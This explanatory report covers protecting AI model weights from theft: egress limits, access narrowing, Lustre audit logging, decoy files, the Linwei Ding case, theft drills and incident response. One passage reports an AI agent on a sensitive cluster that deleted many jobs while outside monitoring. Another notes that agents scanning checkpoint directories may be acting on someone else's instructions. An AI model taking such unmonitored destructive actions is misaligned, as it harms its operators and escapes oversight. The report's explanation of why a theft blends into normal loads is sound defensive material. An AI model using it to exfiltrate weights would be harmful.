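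A thief does not always need all three steps. If each of 60 nodes sends its own part of a checkpoint, the thief does not have to gather the parts first. A thief who reads a copy in an object store outside the cluster does not use the cluster's network, so the cluster's controls cannot stop the transfer.

### How long it takes to move the weights

The hypothetical company's 2 TB of weights contain 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the outgoing connection gives the shortest possible transfer time:

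| Speed | 2 TB | 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | Under 7 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

The smaller size is realistic because a thief can round each weight from 16 bits to 4, a common technique called quantization. The rounded model is usually a little worse but still useful. A company that plans around the full 2 TB will therefore overestimate its time to react by a factor of four.

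### Setting an egress limit

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. RAND notes that the size of leading models makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent, and an egress limit takes advantage of this.

To choose a limit, the company divides the size of the smallest useful copy by the time it needs to notice and stop a theft. If staff might take three days over a holiday weekend, the limit for 0.5 TB is about 15 Mbit/s:

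4 trillion bits ÷ 259,200 seconds ≈ 15.4 million bits per second

The limit has to apply to the cluster's combined traffic, because 60 nodes each sending 100 Mbit/s could move 0.5 TB in 11 minutes. The company also needs to count the total sent over weeks, since a thief sending 1 Mbit/s would move the same amount in 46 days without coming near the limit.

At 15.4 Mbit/s, uploading a full 14 TB checkpoint to the object store would take 84 days. If the company uploads one a day, it needs about 1.3 Gbit/s for that job alone. At that rate, a thief who could use the same route would move 0.5 TB in 51 minutes.

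The upload route should accept only encrypted files listed in a signed manifest and compare the bytes sent with the total in that manifest. It should also check which account owns the destination. Allowing all traffic to a cloud provider's storage service is too broad, because a thief can open an account with the same provider.

Machines that serve the model need another exception. A service that generates 500,000 tokens a second sends about 16 Mbit/s of text, which exceeds the limit. Moving the weights to a new data centre would need a temporary exception or an encrypted drive carried by hand. Every exception should have an owner and an end date, because it gives a thief another possible route.

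### Fewer copies and narrower access

RAND's SL3 limits how many places store weights and how staff can access the weights. Restricted interfaces are practical because most uses of a model do not need "flexible read access to the full weights".

By 2024, RAND knew of one clear and one debatable example of a leading model leaking irretrievably, citing news reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers. Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer for leaking a quantized version of its model. Both developers had shared the weights with outsiders, so stronger protection of their own storage would probably not have prevented either leak.

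The hypothetical company keeps 90 checkpoints on scratch and another 90 in an object store. Deleting half the checkpoints in one directory saves space but barely reduces the risk of theft, because anyone who can read the directory needs to steal only one. Eliminating a whole location, or revoking most people's access to it, helps much more. The company could move each finished checkpoint to one restricted directory, keep one separately encrypted backup, and delete the scratch copy after verifying both. Keeping only one copy would be a mistake, as Kyoto University's data loss showed.

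The 40 people in the project group could then use three services to test a checkpoint, fine-tune it or convert it to another format. The services should accept settings, such as a checkpoint's name and a list of prompts, but no code, because a user's code could write the weights to a file. The converted and fine-tuned models also have to stay in the restricted directory. A few engineers who investigate numerical faults will still need the raw files and can request access for a few hours.

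### What the laboratories say they do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), one of the most detailed public accounts of such measures, describes more than 100 new security controls, including "preliminary" egress limits that the company considered experimental. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until a thief who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to remove the weights before anyone noticed.

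An Anthropic employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also reported central logging, automated alerts and decoys.

These protections, which Anthropic calls ASL-3, do not cover state attackers that specifically target the company or "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition includes many of the employees best placed to steal a model. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the exclusion became this broad in May 2025, the month the protections took effect.

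The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes a later, 186-page document from the company. It lists ten controls on weights, including egress limits, two-person approval and restrictions on cloud storage locations. Anthropic withheld caveats about six of them from the public version without identifying which six. The company also says that no leading developer, itself included, can currently stop the most capable state attackers and insiders.

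In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October 19, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future" (Anthropic, 2026). It aims to have central records of all critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027.

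OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) says that several people must approve access to storage holding sensitive weights. OpenAI's research network can send traffic only to approved internet addresses. The company withholds details of how it detects theft.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's levels as targets for models with particular dangerous abilities, such as SL3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research. These recommendations do not show which protections Google has in place. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, describes how Google monitored data transfers, logged uploads and limited who could open sensitive files. Prosecutors in a trade-secret case have to show that the owner took reasonable precautions, so they had a reason to present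 these measures favourably.

Outside verification is much more limited. Anthropic says outside auditors reviewed the early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, and that it hires testers to simulate attacks. It also holds certifications such as ISO 27001, which show that a company manages security systematically but do not measure how hard its weights are to steal. Comparable public test results for OpenAI's and Google's weight storage are hard to find.

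The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are no more secure than the companies that supply the computers. Anthropic requires those partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, but outsiders cannot tell from the published material how well the partners comply. A customer choosing between suppliers should therefore ask what the last outside test covered, when it took place, and whether the testers tried to extract a large file.

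### What storage records show

Lustre's changelogs, which are lists of events kept on the metadata servers, can record who opens files. According to Buisson (2019), in *Lustre & Security*, each entry can include the user, the group and the client's network address, and the log can include failed attempts. An administrator has to turn on the necessary event types, including those for successful and refused openings. The Lustre Collective says that Lustre 2.17 also collects statistics for each nodemap group, which normally means each tenant.

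| Purpose | Command |
|---|---|
| Record every type of event | `lctl set_param mdd.<fsname>-*.changelog_mask=ALL` |
| Start recording on a metadata target | `lctl --device <fsname>-<MDT number> changelog_register` |
| Include a tenant's nodes | `lctl nodemap_modify --name tenant1 --property audit_mode --value=1` |
| Show data traffic by tenant | `lctl get_param nodemap.*.dt_stats` |
| Show metadata activity by tenant | `lctl get_param nodemap.*.md_stats` |

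A Lustre changelog records that someone opened a file, but not how much they read, because the contents come from the data servers. The tenant statistics measure how much data moved but not which file it came from, so investigators need to match the two records by time. Lustre also limits repeated changelog entries for the same file, so the file may have been opened more often than the changelog shows.

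Someone with root on a client can put a false user ID in the changelog. The client's address is better evidence if the network prevents address forgery. The site should continuously copy the changelog records to a system that storage administrators cannot change, and delete old records from the metadata server so they do not fill it.

Anthropic's August 2026 report includes an example of what happens without such records. An AI agent on a cluster with very sensitive resources deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring did not cover the agent, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone, whereas copying files would have left nothing missing.

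### Why a theft looks like a normal load

Suppose the company's 40 engineers each test a model three times a day. Each test loads 2 TB of weights onto two nodes, which takes 40 seconds over 200-gigabit links. A thief's job on the same two nodes would open the same files, read the same amount and finish in the same time.

The 120 normal loads read 240 TB a day, so one theft would increase the total by only 0.8%. An alarm set at 10% above the daily average would miss it. If an earlier job left the weights in the nodes' page caches, the thief's job might read nothing from the data servers.

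Limiting how fast a tenant can read would not help much either. The Lustre Collective describes planned limits for each tenant, meant to stop tenants from slowing each other down, and gives 10 GB/s as an example. At that speed, reading 2 TB takes 200 seconds. A limit low enough to delay a thief would make normal work impossible.

Other signals are more useful than volume:

| Signal | Normal load | Reason to investigate |
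|---|---|---|
| Account | The testing service | A person, or a service with no need for weights |
| Job | A scheduled job with a recorded approval | No matching job, or a read from a login node |
| Destination | GPU memory, with only text and scores saved | A large new file, or heavy outgoing traffic from the node |
| Time | Soon after the job starts | Hours later, or shortly before an employee leaves |

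With 120 loads a day, a rule that wrongly flags 1% of them produces about 440 false alarms a year. Requiring two such rules to flag the same load reduces this to about four, if their errors are independent, but misses a thief who triggers only one. The data's destination deserves the most weight, because a thief can use an authorized account and run a normal-looking job but still has to send the data somewhere.

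### Decoy files

A decoy is a file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so a single read is enough to raise an alarm. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included fake model weights as decoys for "high precision detection".

The company could create a decoy by filling a 2 TB checkpoint with random numbers and giving it a tempting name, such as that of an unreleased model. The decoy would take up less than 0.2% of the space used by the 90 real checkpoints. It needs the same permissions as the real files nearby, and the changelog has to record each time someone opens it. A thief who copies it may also spend hours transferring worthless data.

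Backup programs and AI coding agents may open every file in a directory, including the decoys, and set off the alarm. The company can exempt the backup program when it runs from its usual node, but it should still investigate alarms set off by agents, because an agent reading through checkpoint directories may be following someone else's instructions. Decoys work poorly against an insider who helped set them up, so only a few people should know which files are fake.

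### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, until May 2, 2023. Ding copied text from the files into a notes application on a work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those, which helped avoid immediate detection.

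Google noticed a separate upload on December 2, 2023, and an investigator questioned Ding within a week. Ding signed a statement on December 8 that all copies were gone, without mentioning the earlier uploads. Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a startup. It then searched Ding's past network activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they began.

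The first indictment of the former Google engineer cited more than 500 files, and the Department of Justice later raised the figure to more than 1,000. The department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes over 2,000 pages about Google's chips, networking hardware and the software that runs them. The charges did not concern model weights.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20, the judge overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government, but upheld the trade-secret convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The defence had described the files as personal notes, and according to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent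 them to anyone.

On September 1, Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network.

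An egress limit would probably not have stopped Ding's uploads, since a few thousand pages are tiny compared with a model. Model weights would have been harder to hide because they are so much larger. But encryption keys and training scripts are as small as Ding's files, so they need limits on who can read them and alerts on where they are sent. Google had records of the uploads long before it discovered them. When an alert involves an employee, investigators should immediately search that person's whole activity history, even if the employee's explanation is convincing.

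### A theft drill

The company can test its controls with a 2 TB file of random numbers that it treats exactly like real weights. A tester with an ordinary engineer's account tries to steal it. Management approves the drill, but the staff who handle alerts do not know the date.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Open the file without approval | The storage server refuses, and the attempt appears in the log |
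| Get temporary access, then copy the file to scratch | The system blocks the copy or raises an alert within minutes |
| Send the file to an outside server the company controls | The network refuses the connection |
| Send it to a test account at the approved cloud provider | The network refuses, because the account is not on the list |
| Send small pieces for a week through an allowed route | The running total raises an alert well before 0.5 TB has left |
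| Open a decoy | The alert names the right account and node |

For each test, the company records how long the alert took and how much data left before someone stopped the transfer. If staff need eight hours to respond and the route allows 1 Gbit/s, a thief could take 3.6 TB, so the company has to either lower the limit or respond faster.

### The first steps after a suspected leak

If data is still leaving, the company should block the outgoing connection immediately. At 10 Gbit/s, another 75 GB leaves each minute, or 15% of a 0.5 TB copy.

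When staff suspect theft, they copy the changelogs and the records from the scheduler, key server, network and object store to a place the suspected accounts cannot reach. They also pause automatic deletion of logs and snapshots. They should take the affected nodes out of service without restarting them or running the usual clean-up, because those steps would erase evidence in memory and on local drives.

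Staff have to revoke keys and credentials, including those for service accounts, those held by vendors and those for the account that triggered the alert. They also have to end open sessions and running jobs, and re-encrypt the remaining files if the thief may have copied file keys.

After a suspected theft, staff need to find all the copies, starting with those listed in the asset inventory. Searching by hash finds exact copies, but a quantized model has a different hash, so staff also look for large files created since the earliest suspicious event. Network records can put an upper limit on how much data left. If only 30 GB went to unknown destinations, a complete 0.5 TB copy did not leave by that route. The company should check its vendors and outside storage separately, since their traffic does not appear in the cluster's records.

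The cluster's operator needs to know about a suspected theft early, because other tenants may be at risk. Contracts may also require notice to customers and data suppliers. If the files contain personal data, the EU's 72-hour notification deadline may apply, so the privacy officer and a lawyer should join the response on the first day. The police may be able to seize a thief's devices, as the FBI did in Ding's case, but they cannot guarantee that no other copy exists.

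Rules on reporting stolen weights differ. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, normally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights should count as a reportable incident. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to report such a theft within five days.
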